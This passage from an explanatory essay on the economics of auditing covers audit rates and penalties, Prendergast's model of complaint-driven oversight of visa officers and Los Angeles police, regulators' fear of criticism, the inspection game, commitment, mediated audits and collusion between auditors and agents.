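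For rare disasters, the number of audits needed becomes impractical. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the office would need about 300,000 clean cases. It would have to audit every decision for 30 years, at a total cost of 150 million if each audit costs 500. If auditors recognise only 80% of disasters, the office would need 375,000 clean cases. If it found a single disaster, it would need about 474,000 cases even with perfect auditors. The calculation also assumes that decisions in the first year resemble those in the thirtieth. A principal worried about such rare events has to search where it expects them, but finding none there does not by itself put a limit on the overall rate.

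### Auditing the claims that liars make

Sometimes the risk signal is a claim that the person under suspicion chose to make. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit with a strict limit on assets. Applicants know what they own, but the agency sees only what they declare and can afford to check only some of the declarations.

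Das and colleagues model a large population in which each member belongs to one of several types, ordered by the payment that an honest claim would bring. Everyone declares a type and receives the payment for it. The agency commits in advance to an audit rate for each declaration, and every audit costs it the same amount. An audit always exposes a lie, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment, so nobody would lie if an audit were certain. Das and colleagues assume that the agents are adversarial, meaning that they settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency when there are several.

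Someone who falsely declares type k can expect

pay(k) − p(k) × pen(k)

where p(k) is the audit rate for that declaration and pen(k) is the penalty. Let u be the value of the most profitable lie. The penalty does not depend on who the liar really is, so u is essentially the same for everybody. People whose honest claim would bring more than u tell the truth, and people whose honest claim would bring less than u lie. A single threshold therefore separates honest from dishonest applicants, and those who lie are the ones with least to gain from honesty.

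In one of the paper's examples, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If the agency audits a fraction p of the high claims, applicants of the lower type expect 2 − 4p from lying and 1 from telling the truth, so they tell the truth if p is more than a quarter. At exactly a quarter they are indifferent, and under the pessimistic assumption that indifferent applicants lie, the agency's payoff per applicant drops from almost 1.875 to 0.25. The agency should therefore audit slightly more than a quarter of the high claims and none of the low ones, which nobody has a reason to fake. Border and Sobel's tax collector concentrated on low reports because those are the ones taxpayers have a reason to fake.

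Auditing enough to make everyone honest is not always worthwhile. In Das and colleagues' simulations, when most applicants qualified for the highest payment, the agency did better by letting the rest claim it too than by auditing so many honest people. An agency that aimed to maximise everyone's welfare, including the applicants', audited less and tolerated more lying than one that aimed to maximise only its own payoff.

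Das and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, the agency gains nothing from adaptive auditing, which means waiting for the week's claims and auditing more if suspiciously many people ask for the top payment. The agency must know how common each type is. Each applicant must be too small a part of the population to affect the overall pattern of claims. The penalty must not grow proportionally faster than the payment, so doubling the payment at most doubles the penalty. A penalty equal to a fixed sum plus a multiple of the payment meets this last condition.

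The proof depends on applicants caring only about the audit rates they end up facing. If an adaptive rule leads to certain rates and a certain pattern of claims, the agency could have announced those rates from the start, and applicants would have had no reason to change their claims. An adaptive rule can still prevent bad patterns, for instance if the agency threatens to audit everyone when the claims look wrong. But under the assumption about penalties, fixed rates set just beyond the point where applicants are indifferent achieve almost exactly the same payoff.

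Risk signals are still useful under this result, because the fixed rates already differ from one claim to another. An agency that does not know how common each type is can also still benefit from changing its rates. If it tries different rates over many rounds, its average shortfall against the best fixed rates shrinks towards zero. Das and colleagues leave open what happens with small groups of applicants or with auditors who make mistakes.

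### When the number of auditors is fixed

An agency often cannot add auditors when claims increase, so each false claim makes the others less likely to be caught. Suppose the agency in the example has 1,000 applicants and can carry out 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the high payment and the agency can audit 40% of them, which is more than enough to deter lying. If everyone claims the high payment, it can audit only 20%, which is too few to deter it. Either universal honesty or universal lying can therefore persist once established. A result by Das and colleagues implies that the agency needs more than 250 audits to rule out universal lying, although just over 125 would keep people honest if they started out that way.

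Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, worked out how best to use a fixed number of audits when the principal is handing out something that everyone wants. In one of their examples, a regulator gives firms free carbon permits. Each firm knows how many permits it ought to have but would like as many as possible. Under the best policy, a firm can accept a basic allotment without an audit, or it can ask for more and enter a pool from which the regulator audits firms at random. An audited firm gets exactly what it asked for if it told the truth and nothing if it lied. A firm in the pool that isn't audited gets less than it asked for. Honest firms in the pool therefore hope to be audited, much like the honest people who received a rebate from Border and Sobel's collector.

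The audit rate rises with the size of the request, just enough to make all lies equally profitable. If one lie were worse for a firm than the others, the regulator would be using more audits or withholding more permits than it needed to deter that lie. This determines the exact rates. If the basic allotment is 16 permits, a request that would bring 32 permits without an audit must carry a 50% chance of one, and a request that would bring 64 must carry a 75% chance. A liar can then expect 16 permits from either request.

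The regulator sometimes leaves auditors idle. If few firms ask for more than the basic allotment, it gains nothing by auditing the rest, even though it is already paying the auditors. The scheme also treats equally honest firms differently by chance. Brzustowski and Erlanson acknowledge that people may disagree about whether that is fair.

### Audits that the agent asks for

Many organisations let people decide whether to face an audit. A division manager can spend up to a limit without approval, but must send documents to headquarters to justify anything above it. Sales staff can often offer small discounts on their own but need a supervisor's consent for large ones. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, call this arrangement a threshold with an escape clause. In their model, the manager knows how much spending is worthwhile but always wants to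 spend somewhat more than headquarters would. If he asks for an audit, headquarters learns how much is worthwhile and approves that amount.

Halac and Yared showed that this arrangement is the best available if audits are cheap enough. Auditing large requests also restrains managers who never make one, because they cannot get a large budget by pretending to need it. Headquarters should leave some managers unaudited, however cheap audits are.

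If audits are more expensive, headquarters may do better to audit only medium-sized requests and approve the largest without an audit. This reduces the number of audits, but it tempts managers with medium-sized needs to claim large ones. To prevent that, headquarters has to make the unaudited budgets so large that even a manager who likes to spend would find them excessive. If headquarters cannot commit to budgets it knows are wasteful, the ordinary escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile.

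Agents can also supply proof themselves. *The Division of Surplus and the Burden of Proof* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) considers a taxpayer who can pay for certified accounts and a tax authority that audits only if the taxpayer provides no proof. The best policy rewards taxpayers for proving that they declared everything, which saves the authority some audits and makes honesty more attractive. Because honest taxpayers always gain under this policy, the authority does not need to make audits certain. It audits at random, and less often the more a taxpayer declares.

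Letting agents request audits is less useful for controlling hidden effort. If a visa officer could choose which of her decisions the auditors examined, she would submit those she had checked most carefully, and the auditors would never see her careless ones. The division manager has to ask for an audit because he cannot get the extra money without one. To put the officer in the same position, the office would have to withhold something she wants, such as credit towards promotion, for every decision she did not submit.

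## When do complaints make an agent's decisions worse?

Since only refused applicants complain, a visa officer who grants every application never faces a complaint. If complaints lead to audits and audits to penalties, she has a reason to give visas to people she believes do not qualify. Prendergast built his 2003 model to study this incentive and what a principal can do about it.

In the visa office, the clients are the applicants. Half of them qualify, and each knows whether he does. A correct decision is worth 1 to the office and a wrong one is worth nothing. Events happen in this order:

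1. The office announces how often it will audit each kind of case, and the penalty D for an officer whose decision turns out to be wrong.
2. The officer decides whether to take care, then forms a view of the applicant.
3. She grants or refuses the visa.
4. The applicant complains or stays silent.
5. The office audits at the rate it announced. If it finds an error, it reverses the decision and imposes the penalty.

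Audits never make mistakes, and complaining costs the applicant a tiny amount, so nobody complains about a decision that an audit would confirm.

### Clients who report every error

Prendergast starts with clients who report all errors, including those in their own favour. Many ordinary customers almost do this. Someone sent shoes in the wrong size complains whether they are too large or too small, so a shop that hears nothing can assume it sent the right pair.

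Let q be the probability that a careful officer judges a case correctly (q1 above), and suppose the cases are hard enough that q is 0.6. A careless officer guesses and is right half the time. Suppose also that it costs the office r²/2 to learn the truth about a case with probability r. A small increase in r then costs the office r times the increase and gains it the probability of error times the increase, so the best audit rate equals the probability that the decision is wrong.

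If clients report every error, that probability is 1 after a complaint and 0 otherwise. The office audits all the cases with complaints, which are 40% of the total, and no others, and it corrects every error. The officer has no reason to decide against her own judgement, because doing so would only make a complaint more likely.

### Clients who report only errors against them

Visa applicants, by contrast, all want a visa whether or not they qualify, just as guilty and innocent suspects all want to go free. In this version of the model, every wrongly refused applicant complains and nobody else does. A complaint still proves that an error occurred, so the office would like to audit every complaint. But 40% of grants are also wrong, and the office cannot tell which ones, so it would like to audit 40% of grants too. It can ignore refusals without complaints, since those are all correct.

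Now consider an officer who has taken care and concluded that an applicant does not qualify. If she refuses him, she is wrong with probability 1 − q. He then complains, and she can expect to lose (1 − q) × r(refusal, complaint) × D. If she grants the visa against her own judgement, she is wrong with probability q, but nobody complains. The auditors will find the error only if they happen to check that grant, so she can expect to lose q × r(grant, no complaint) × D. She prefers an honest refusal only if

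(1 − q) · r(refusal, complaint) ≤ q · r(grant, no complaint)

This is the truth-telling condition. The penalty D appears on both sides and cancels out, so the office can satisfy the condition only by changing how often it audits each kind of case, not by punishing harder.

At the office's preferred rates, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the officer grants the visa. With this cost formula, the condition fails for every officer who is less than perfectly accurate. An officer who intends to grant every visa has no reason to study the files, so half the decisions are wrong, and the office corrects 40% of those. After paying for the audits, it is left with 0.62 per case. If the office abolished the penalty and paid a flat wage, its officers would guess, but they would have no reason to misreport their guesses. Applicants' complaints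 would then be informative, and the office would be left with about 0.69 per case.

### The best audit rates

The office can satisfy the condition by auditing fewer complaints, more grants, or both. Write x for the audit rate after a complaint and y for the rate after a grant. Complaints arise in (1 − q)/2 of cases and grants in half of them, so the gain from auditing, net of its cost, is

(1 − q)/2 × (x − x²/2) + 1/2 × [(1 − q)y − y²/2]

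The condition just holds when y = (1 − q)x/q. Substituting this and choosing the best x gives

x = q/(1 − q + q²) and y = (1 − q)/(1 − q + q²)

For q = 0.6 these are about 0.79 and 0.53. The table compares the arrangements, assuming that the officer takes care in all three.

| Situation | Complaints audited | Grants audited without a complaint | Share of all cases audited | Share of all cases in which an audit corrects an error |
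|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients report every error | 100% | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Clients report only wrongful refusals, and officers are honest regardless | 100% | 40% | 40% | 28% |
| Clients report only wrongful refusals, and officers need a reason to be honest | 79% | 53% | 42% | 26% |

In the bottom row, the office audits more cases than in the middle row and corrects fewer errors. It leaves about a fifth of complaints unexamined although it knows that every one is justified, and it checks routine grants more often than their error rate warrants. The office still gets about 0.73 per case before the cost of the officer's care, only slightly less than the 0.74 it would get if its officers were honest regardless, even though an outsider would probably call its auditing incompetent.

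The distortion is largest when an officer's judgement is least reliable. For an officer who is right 90% of the time, the office does best to audit 99% of complaints and 11% of grants, almost the same as the 100% and 10% it would choose anyway. The office ignores more complaints about its less able officers, who make more mistakes, because they are the most afraid of a complaint after a refusal and so the most likely to give in. Prendergast found that if q is below about 0.53, the office does better to give up on incentives, even when care takes the officer almost no effort.

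Clients do worse in the bottom row than in the middle row. In the middle row, every qualified applicant eventually gets a visa because the office corrects every wrongful refusal. In the bottom row, about 8% of qualified applicants do not get one, and the share of unqualified applicants who keep a visa falls from 24% to 19%. Prendergast describes this as oversight biased against consumers, although more people still end up with a visa than qualify for one.

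Complaints also make decisions slower. If officers learn more by waiting, they become surer of their refusals and less afraid of complaints. Suppose a delay raises accuracy from 60% to 65%. The improvement is worth about 0.028 per case to an office whose officers would be honest anyway, and about 0.032 to one that has to keep its officers honest, so the second office will accept somewhat longer delays.

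### Care and honesty together

Prendergast states the conditions for care and for honesty separately, but an officer can abandon both at once, and at audit rates of 79% and 53% she would. If she grants every visa without opening the file, she is wrong half the time and the office audits 53% of her grants, so she expects to lose about 0.26D per case. A careful and honest officer expects to lose the same amount and also bears the burden of care, d. An officer who is exactly indifferent between refusing honestly and giving in gains nothing from her own judgement, so she will not make the effort to form one.

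The office therefore has to audit slightly fewer complaints and slightly more grants than the table's rates of 79% and 53%. If it audits 75% of complaints and 55% of grants, the agent does best by working carefully and honestly, as long as D is at least about 67 times d. A heavier penalty would let the office stay closer to the table's rates. So the size of the penalty matters, but no penalty works unless the audit rates change too.

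### Why not let clients decide?

Prendergast argues that a principal should not use officials where clients want what the principal wants for them. Clients know their own circumstances best, so the principal can let them choose, as shops do. Where clients always want the same thing regardless of merit, letting them choose means giving it to everyone, and even an imperfect official does better. But those clients also keep quiet about errors in their favour, so complaints are a poor way to control officials in the cases where officials are needed. We can therefore learn little about how well the police are run by comparing them with a department store's complaints desk.

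Charging clients can make it practical to let them choose. A patient who pays part of the cost of a test has less reason to ask for one he doesn't need, although he then bears more of the financial risk of falling ill. In other cases a price would defeat the purpose. If students could buy an A, or suspects could pay to avoid arrest, they would have less reason to study or obey the law.

Prendergast concludes that such agencies exist only where clients cannot be trusted, but this assumes that clients know the truth about their own cases. A patient often doesn't know whether he needs a scan, so he may need a doctor's judgement even if he wants exactly what the insurer wants. The conclusion also assumes that the two kinds of error are about equally harmful. Prendergast gives emergency calls as an exception, because failing to send help to someone in danger is so harmful that callers should get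 it on request, even though some will abuse the service.

### What the result depends on

Prendergast assumed infallible auditors to rule out nuisance complaints. If auditors sometimes condemn correct decisions, a rightly refused applicant may complain in the hope that they will make a mistake. If all refused applicants complain, a complaint carries no information, and if the auditors' mistakes are rare, the office does best to audit about 40% of refusals and 40% of grants. Officers are tempted to give in when complaints are good evidence of error. Here they are not, so the truth-telling condition holds easily at those rates (0.16 against 0.24), but audits correct errors in only 16% of cases.

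An office that kept auditing every complaint would make officers more tempted to grant visas against their own judgement. If its auditors catch 80% of errors and condemn 10% of correct decisions, an officer is penalised for 38% of honest refusals and 21% of visas granted against their judgement.

The assumed penalty is more questionable than the assumption that auditors are infallible. Prendergast calls his reward function ad hoc. An officer loses D if an audit finds her wrong, whichever kind of error she made, and gains nothing if it finds her right. In another article he replaced the penalty with a concern for reputation, so an audit could help or harm an officer's career. Officers still wanted to avoid audits, because complaints prompt audits of errors more often than of good work. A bonus for decisions that pass an audit would not help either. The office never audits a correct refusal,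 since no one complains about it, so only officers who grant visas could earn the bonus.

Using the same penalty for both errors is a much more important restriction. If the office could set a penalty of 25d for a wrongful grant and 10d for a wrongful refusal, it could audit every complaint and 40% of grants, and careful, honest work would leave an officer at least as well off as any alternative. The distortions in the table would disappear. So the model applies best where the principal does not fully control how much a complaint hurts the agent, for instance because colleagues hear about it, or where any serious finding ends a career.

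The model also allows only the client to complain, but in policing, the victim of a burglary can complain that an officer let the burglar go. Prendergast thought the model was most relevant where the people harmed by leniency do not know about it or are too poorly organised to object, as when an official pays unemployment benefit to someone who doesn't qualify.

### The Los Angeles police

Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, tested the idea on the Los Angeles Police Department, which made complaints much more dangerous for officers in 1998 and much less so in 2002. After a scandal over crimes by an anti-gang squad in the Rampart district, the department's Internal Affairs Division began investigating every complaint against an officer in 1998. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000. The department had been removing about 13 officers a year for misconduct, and in 1998 it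 dismissed 60.

Even an unfounded complaint kept an officer from winning promotion or a transfer while it was open, and in 1999 the average investigation took almost nine months. Many officers believed that gang members were coordinating complaints to hold back the careers of effective officers. In a 1999 survey, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake.

By 2002 the backlog of cases had become unmanageable. That November the department allowed commanding officers to classify complaints as "non-disciplinary", which ruled out punishment, and it did not publicise the change. Complaints stayed above 5,000 a year, but the number the department upheld fell from 3,256 in the first half of 2002 to 916 in the first half of 2006.

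Arrests fell when complaints became riskier for officers and rose when that risk fell. Arrests per reported crime dropped by 40% between 1998 and 2002 and were back at their 1998 level by 2006. For the more serious crimes, they dropped by 29% and recovered about half of the loss. Officers called driving past trouble without stopping "drive and wave". Narcotics arrests fell by about 45% and prostitution arrests by about 40% (the paper's abstract rounds these declines to almost 50%). Narcotics arrests then recovered completely. After the 2002 change, street stops rose from about 587,000 that year to 869,000 in 2004, and officers used force more often.

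The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices other parts of the county, did not change its complaints procedure, and its arrests per crime stayed within 4% of their 1998 level. The rate also changed little at nine of its stations surrounded by areas the city police patrol. Arrests by other agencies working inside the city, such as the California Highway Patrol, did not follow the city police's pattern either.

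The size of the effect is less certain than the headline figure suggests. When Prendergast compared the two forces station by station for serious crimes, he estimated a fall of about a quarter, or 12% if common crimes count for more than rare ones. Not every lost arrest harmed the public, because the reform was meant to stop unlawful arrests, and the scandal led to more than 100 convictions being overturned.

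Homicide figures are some evidence that the withdrawal did harm. Homicides rose by 49% in the city between 1998 and 2002 but did not change in the Sheriff's areas, and then fell by 35% in the city by 2006. But homicides had been falling faster in the city before 1998, so the two areas already had different trends. Prendergast draws no conclusion about crime as a whole.

### Other explanations for Los Angeles

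Prendergast gives several reasons to doubt that the scandal reduced arrests directly, for instance by making residents less willing to help the police. The scandal broke in 1997 and 1998, but most of the fall in arrests came from 2000 onwards, after officers had had time to see how investigations ended. An earlier scandal, the beating of Rodney King, led to six days of rioting after a jury acquitted four officers, yet arrests relative to serious crimes fell by only 18% afterwards, compared with 39% after 1998. Public reaction to the rule change is also unlikely to explain the recovery in arrests, because the public had not heard about it.

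The city also signed an agreement with the US Department of Justice that took effect in 2001 and required officers to document their stops and follow stricter rules on force. Arrests rose after 2002, even though the agreement should, if anything, have discouraged them.

A change of leadership is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the rise in arrests after 2002. William Bratton took over as chief that year and set out to reduce crime and improve morale, either of which could have led to more arrests. Prendergast does not discuss this alternative explanation, and the comparison with the Sheriff's Department cannot rule it out, because Bratton ran only the city force. According to NBC Los Angeles' *Study LAPD Capable of Improving*, researchers later found that stops became much more likely to end in arrest between 2002 and 2008, and that prosecutors filed more felony charges from those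 arrests. These findings are as consistent with better management as with relief from complaints. The fall in arrests before 2002 is therefore stronger evidence for Prendergast's account than the recovery afterward.

The comparison between types of crime gives the account only weak support. Drug dealing and prostitution usually have no victim who will object if an officer ignores them, so arrests for them should have fallen furthest. Narcotics arrests fell by 40–45% and other arrests by 34%, a small difference that was not statistically significant at station level. Prendergast infers that even when a crime had a victim, the victim had little influence over officers. His evidence is that in early 2005 only 9 of the 71 neglect-of-duty complaints the department upheld concerned a failure to investigate properly. A sceptic could equally conclude that officers were withdrawing for some reason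 unrelated to who could complain.

The 2002 reversal went much further than the model would justify. Between 2007 and 2009 the department received 800 complaints of racial profiling and upheld none. An office following the model would ignore some justified complaints but check leniency more often. Los Angeles appears to have ignored justified complaints without checking leniency more often.

### Letting victims complain too

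Prendergast's proposed remedy is to give victims more influence alongside suspects. His 2021 model adds a choice that the earlier one lacked: an officer can ignore a crime, confront the suspect lawfully, or confront him with excessive force. An officer who means to act lawfully may still find that an encounter gets out of hand, or that investigators misjudge it. She will confront the suspect only if

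B + vD ≥ c + muD

Here B is what the better chance of an arrest is worth to her, and c is the trouble of confronting the suspect. She is punished with probability v if she ignores the victim, and with probability u after an encounter that involved excessive force or seemed to. A lawful encounter ends up in that category with probability m.

Raising u deters excessive force, which is the purpose of such reforms, but it also raises the right-hand side. If m is 0.2, v must rise by two percentage points for every ten-point rise in u, or some officers will stop confronting suspects. The 1998 reform raised u and, on Prendergast's reading, left v close to zero. Body cameras could have the same effect, because footage makes suspects' complaints more credible without helping victims prove neglect.

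The department could instead punish neglect more severely than misconduct towards suspects, much as the visa office could punish wrongful grants more severely than wrongful refusals. But the department's heaviest penalty is probably dismissal, so it would have to give officers who abuse suspects a lighter penalty than that, which would make abuse more attractive.

Raising v is difficult too. Police make an arrest in only about a fifth of serious crimes, so a victim whose burglar goes free cannot tell whether the police tried to catch him. Drug dealing has no obvious victim. Prendergast therefore also suggests auditing unsolved cases at random to see whether the officer followed them up, although complaints were supposed to make such checks unnecessary.

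### Regulators who want to avoid criticism

Complaints can bias decisions even when no one imposes a formal penalty. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a regulator who wants to do a good job but also cares what her profession and future employers think of her. She sets the prices that a power company may charge, and should cut them if the company's costs have fallen and otherwise leave them unchanged. Only the company knows for certain whether its costs have fallen. The company makes it known that it will protest publicly if she cuts prices by mistake, but say nothing if she mistakenly leaves them unchanged.

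Suppose able regulators judge correctly 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, and the two are equally common. Observers cannot tell them apart, so they initially give any regulator a 50% chance of being able. If both kinds follow their judgement, observers raise this estimate to 60% after a price cut that proves right, lower it to 20% after one that proves wrong, and keep it at 50% if the regulator leaves prices alone. For an able regulator who cuts prices, the estimate rises to 56% on average. For a less able one it falls to 44%, so if she cares enough about her reputation, she will sometimes leave prices alone when she believes she should cut them.

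If less able regulators never cut prices, observers would take any cut as proof of ability, and a less able regulator would gain by making one. Leaver showed that less able regulators therefore cut prices some of the time, and that they favor the company more often the more they care about their reputations.

The model predicts that a regulator with a longer term of office should worry less about her reputation and be readier to cut prices, because she lives with the results of her decisions for longer and her next job is further away. This prediction distinguishes fear of criticism from corruption. If companies were bribing regulators, Leaver argued, longer terms should have the opposite effect, because they give the two sides more time to build trust.

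Leaver tested this on American state commissions that regulate electricity companies. Companies ask for a formal review when they want higher prices, so a commission that wants lower prices has to start a review itself. Lengthening commissioners' terms from five to six years raised the probability that a company faced a review in a given year by about 12 percentage points when operating costs were at their lowest, and had no effect when they were at their highest. Longer terms never made reviews less likely, contrary to the bribery prediction. They were also associated with slightly lower household electricity prices.

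Leaver estimated that each extra year in a regulator's term saved a household about $20 per year, but this assumes a household used 105 million BTU of electricity, or nearly 31,000 kilowatt-hours. At a more typical 10,000 kilowatt-hours, the saving would be about $7. The main result was also missing from the simpler versions of the analysis that allowed for fixed differences between companies. Term length is an indirect measure of how much a regulator fears criticism, and states that choose longer terms may differ in other ways that affect how they regulate, although Leaver used statistical methods meant to allow for this.

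If her interpretation is right, short terms introduced to prevent corruption can make regulators more timid. This is because regulators with short terms are considered for their next job sooner, and the companies they regulate are best placed to embarrass them.

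## What makes a principal carry out audits, and an auditor report truthfully?

The threat of an audit works only if agents believe that the principal will carry it out and that the auditor will report what he finds. Both beliefs can be wrong. If the threat makes every agent comply, audits will find nothing, so the principal can save money by skipping them once the work is done. An auditor who finds something may earn more by keeping quiet about it.

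The police department that audits one stop in ten pays 500 per audit. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1,000 to it, an audit corrects any error it finds, and the penalty is a lost promotion, which brings in no money. The department gains from the audits because they make its officers careful. But careful officers get only one stop in ten wrong, so auditing one of their stops recovers 100 on average. Auditing a careless officer's stop would recover 400, which is still less than the audit costs. When the time comes to audit, the department would therefore rather not, whether it believes its officers were careful or careless, and officers who realise this have no reason to take care.

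### The inspection game

Game theorists study a simple version of this problem called the inspection game. An agent decides whether to comply or shirk, and a principal decides whether to audit, without seeing the agent's choice. An agent who shirks gains g but incurs a penalty D if the principal audits him. An audit costs the principal c, and catching a violation is worth R to the principal. D is greater than g, and R is greater than c.

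Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the principal always audited, the agent would comply, and the principal would do better to stop auditing. If it never audited, the agent would shirk, and auditing would pay again. In equilibrium each side is therefore unpredictable, and does each thing just often enough to leave the other indifferent. The agent is indifferent when his gain equals the expected penalty, g = rD. The principal is indifferent when an audit's cost equals the expected value of what it finds, c = vR, where v is the violation rate. So

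r = g/D and v = c/R

With g = 10, D = 100, c = 5 and R = 50, the principal audits 10% of cases and agents shirk in 10% of cases. The result is the same whether every agent shirks 10% of the time or 10% of the agents always shirk, as long as the principal cannot tell them apart.

| Change | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Penalty doubles to 200 | 5% | 10% |
| Agent's gain from shirking doubles to 20 | 20% | 10% |
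| Cost of an audit halves to 2.5 | 10% | 5% |
| Value of catching a violation doubles to 100 | 10% | 5% |

A heavier penalty reduces audits but not violations. If violations fell below 10%, an audit would bring in less than the 5 it costs, so the principal would stop auditing and agents would start shirking again. The principal gains nothing from auditing less, because the 0.25 per case it saves on audits equals the 0.25 it loses by catching half as many violations. To reduce violations, the principal has to make audits cheaper or gain more from each violation it catches.

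A principal can gain more by keeping the fines. If R is the fine, doubling it from 100 to 200 does reduce violations, from 5% to 2.5%. But a principal that keeps the fines also profits from its auditors' mistakes. If they condemn one in ten honest agents, a fine of 100 brings in an average of 10 from each audit of an honest agent, twice what the audit costs. The principal would then want to audit everybody, at the expense of honest agents.

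If the principal could instead bind itself in advance to audit slightly more than 10% of cases, whatever it expected to find, nobody would shirk and the audits would cost about 0.5 per case. Economists call this ability commitment. If each violation does 50 worth of harm and catching it undoes the harm, a principal without commitment loses 5 per case, ten times as much. Becker's argument for rare audits and heavy penalties also depends on commitment. Doubling the penalty halves the cost of auditing for a principal with commitment, but gains nothing for a principal that lacks it and does not collect the penalty.

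Sometimes the principal has to bind itself to audit less, as Prendergast's visa office did with complaints. The inspection game also leaves out honest mistakes. Audits find some even in careful work, and if correcting them is worth more than the audit costs, the principal will audit without a prior commitment. For this to hold in the police department, a correct decision would have to be worth at least 5,000.

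### Contracts without commitment

*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) works out the best contract for a principal who cannot commit to auditing. *Mediated Audits* (Pollrich, 2015) describes the setting as a buyer ordering goods from a supplier. The supplier's costs are either low or high, and only the supplier knows which. A supplier with low costs is tempted to claim high ones and keep the difference. The buyer can audit after delivery and fine a supplier who lied.

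Suppose half the suppliers have low costs, an audit costs 5, and a supplier caught lying pays the buyer 100. The buyer will audit claims of high costs only if at least 5% of them are false. Some low-cost suppliers must therefore lie in equilibrium, here just over 5% of them. In Khalil's terms, the buyer trades off efficiency against noncompliance.

Khalil found that a buyer who cannot commit to auditing audits more often than one who can. In the inspection game the two rates are almost the same, because the gain from shirking is fixed. In the supply contract, a liar's gain grows with the quantity the buyer orders from suppliers who claim high costs. A buyer who can commit keeps that quantity down to make lying less attractive. A buyer who cannot commit orders more than would be efficient for a high-cost supplier, because some of the suppliers claiming high costs really have low ones. This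 raises the gain from lying, so the buyer has to audit more often to deter it.

### Ways to bind the principal

The simplest remedy is to publish the audit rule, which works best when the rule is not random. If a tax office promises to audit every claim above 10,000, one unaudited claim of 12,000 proves that it broke its promise. Pollrich points out that a random rule is extremely difficult to enforce by contract, because an outsider can hardly tell whether the principal is following it. Outsiders can at least count the audits. A department that handles 10,000 stops a year and promises to audit a tenth of them should be able to show 1,000 audit files, and it can draw the case numbers in public. But counting files will not expose a department that does superficial audits to save money.

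A principal can be motivated to keep its promise to audit partly by its reputation. Suppose the principal in the inspection game values next year's money at 90% of this year's. Keeping its promise costs 0.5 per case. If it stops auditing, it pays nothing until the agents notice and 5 per case from then on, so it gains by stopping only if they take at least 22 years to notice. Reputation therefore gives a patient principal a strong reason to keep auditing, but a manager who will change jobs in two years can claim the savings and leave her successor with the violations. Reputation also depends on agents seeing audits happen. An officer who makes 100 stops a year and expects one in ten to be audited will soon become suspicious if none are. If she expects one in 1,000, she has a 90% chance of seeing no audits in a year even if the principal keeps its promise, so a reputation for rare audits with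 huge penalties is the hardest to build.

A principal can also hand the decision to someone who wants to audit. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) considers a government that cannot commit to auditing particular tax returns. Such a government can do as well as one with full commitment by giving a manager authority over audits and a simple incentive scheme based on publicly observable totals. It does worse if it keeps the authority and commits to the same totals.

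The inspection game suggests why a separate office helps. An office that can spend its budget only on audits gives up nothing by auditing, so it will keep auditing even when violations are very rare, as long as it gets some credit for those it finds. But a finance ministry that sees 1,000 audits and no violations may conclude that the office is unnecessary and cut its budget for the next year, although the audits may have prevented violations. An office that expects such cuts has a reason to report violations that did not happen.

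### A mediator who knows more than the principal

Pollrich proposed a less familiar remedy, in which the supplier reports its costs in confidence to a mediator. The mediator picks a contract from a prearranged lottery and privately advises the buyer whether to audit. The buyer sees the contract but not the report.

Suppose there are 1,000 suppliers with low costs and 1,000 with high costs, all of whom report honestly. The mediator gives the same contract to 190 high-cost suppliers and 10 low-cost ones, and advises the buyer to audit all 200. The audits cost 1,000. The 10 low-cost suppliers each pay a fine of 100, so the buyer gets the 1,000 back and has no reason to ignore the advice. A low-cost supplier has a 1% chance of paying the fine if it reports honestly and a 19% chance if it claims high costs, so lying raises its expected fine by 18.

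Under Khalil's contract, some low-cost suppliers lie, escape an audit and produce the small quantity meant for high-cost suppliers. The mediator can instead give these low-cost suppliers the larger order that suits their costs. Pollrich proved that whenever Khalil's contract relies on random audits, a contract with a mediator earns the buyer strictly more.

The 10 suppliers pay a fine even though they told the truth. Pollrich acknowledged that this reverses the usual idea of punishment, and the buyer has to compensate low-cost suppliers through the price. The reports must also be kept secret from the buyer. If the buyer could read them, it would audit only the 10 suppliers who are sure to pay, and a liar among the other 190 would escape audit.

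Even the best mediator cannot fully replace commitment. With these figures, a buyer who could commit would find audits worthwhile once the fine exceeded 5, but in Pollrich's model a buyer who relies on a mediator needs a fine of more than 10, and possibly much more. Pollrich suggested that consultants could act as mediators by negotiating the contract and later advising on audits, though someone would then have to trust the consultants. The scheme also needs an agent with private information to report, so it would not help with an officer who never checked the man's story.

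### When the agent can pay the auditor

An auditor is also an agent whose effort is usually hidden, and he may find it easier to copy last year's figures than to collect new ones. The effort condition applies to him as it does to the officer, so someone has to check some of his work and reward or penalize him for the result. But an auditor who works hard and finds a violation could still take a bribe to leave it out of his report.

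Collusion is an agreement between auditor and agent to deceive the principal. Kofman and Lawarree, in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), credit Jean Tirole with the first study, in 1986, of bribes in a hierarchy of principal, supervisor (here the auditor) and agent. If a finding would cost the agent 100, he will pay the auditor up to 100 to suppress it. To keep the auditor honest, the principal has to offer at least as much for reporting it. If the penalty is a fine, the whole fine goes to the auditor, but if it is dismissal, the principal has to find the money elsewhere.

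*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) concludes, contrary to Becker, that the principal should stop short of maximum deterrence, even if punishments have no upper limit, nobody minds risk and audits are free. A heavier punishment raises the bribe the manager is willing to offer, and so raises the cost of preventing collusion. Auditing less often with a proportionally larger penalty doesn't reduce this cost. If the police department had to match the bribes that its careful officers would pay over their honest errors, it would spend 10 per case on rewards whether it audited one stop in ten with a penalty of 1,000 or one in 100 with a penalty of 10,000.

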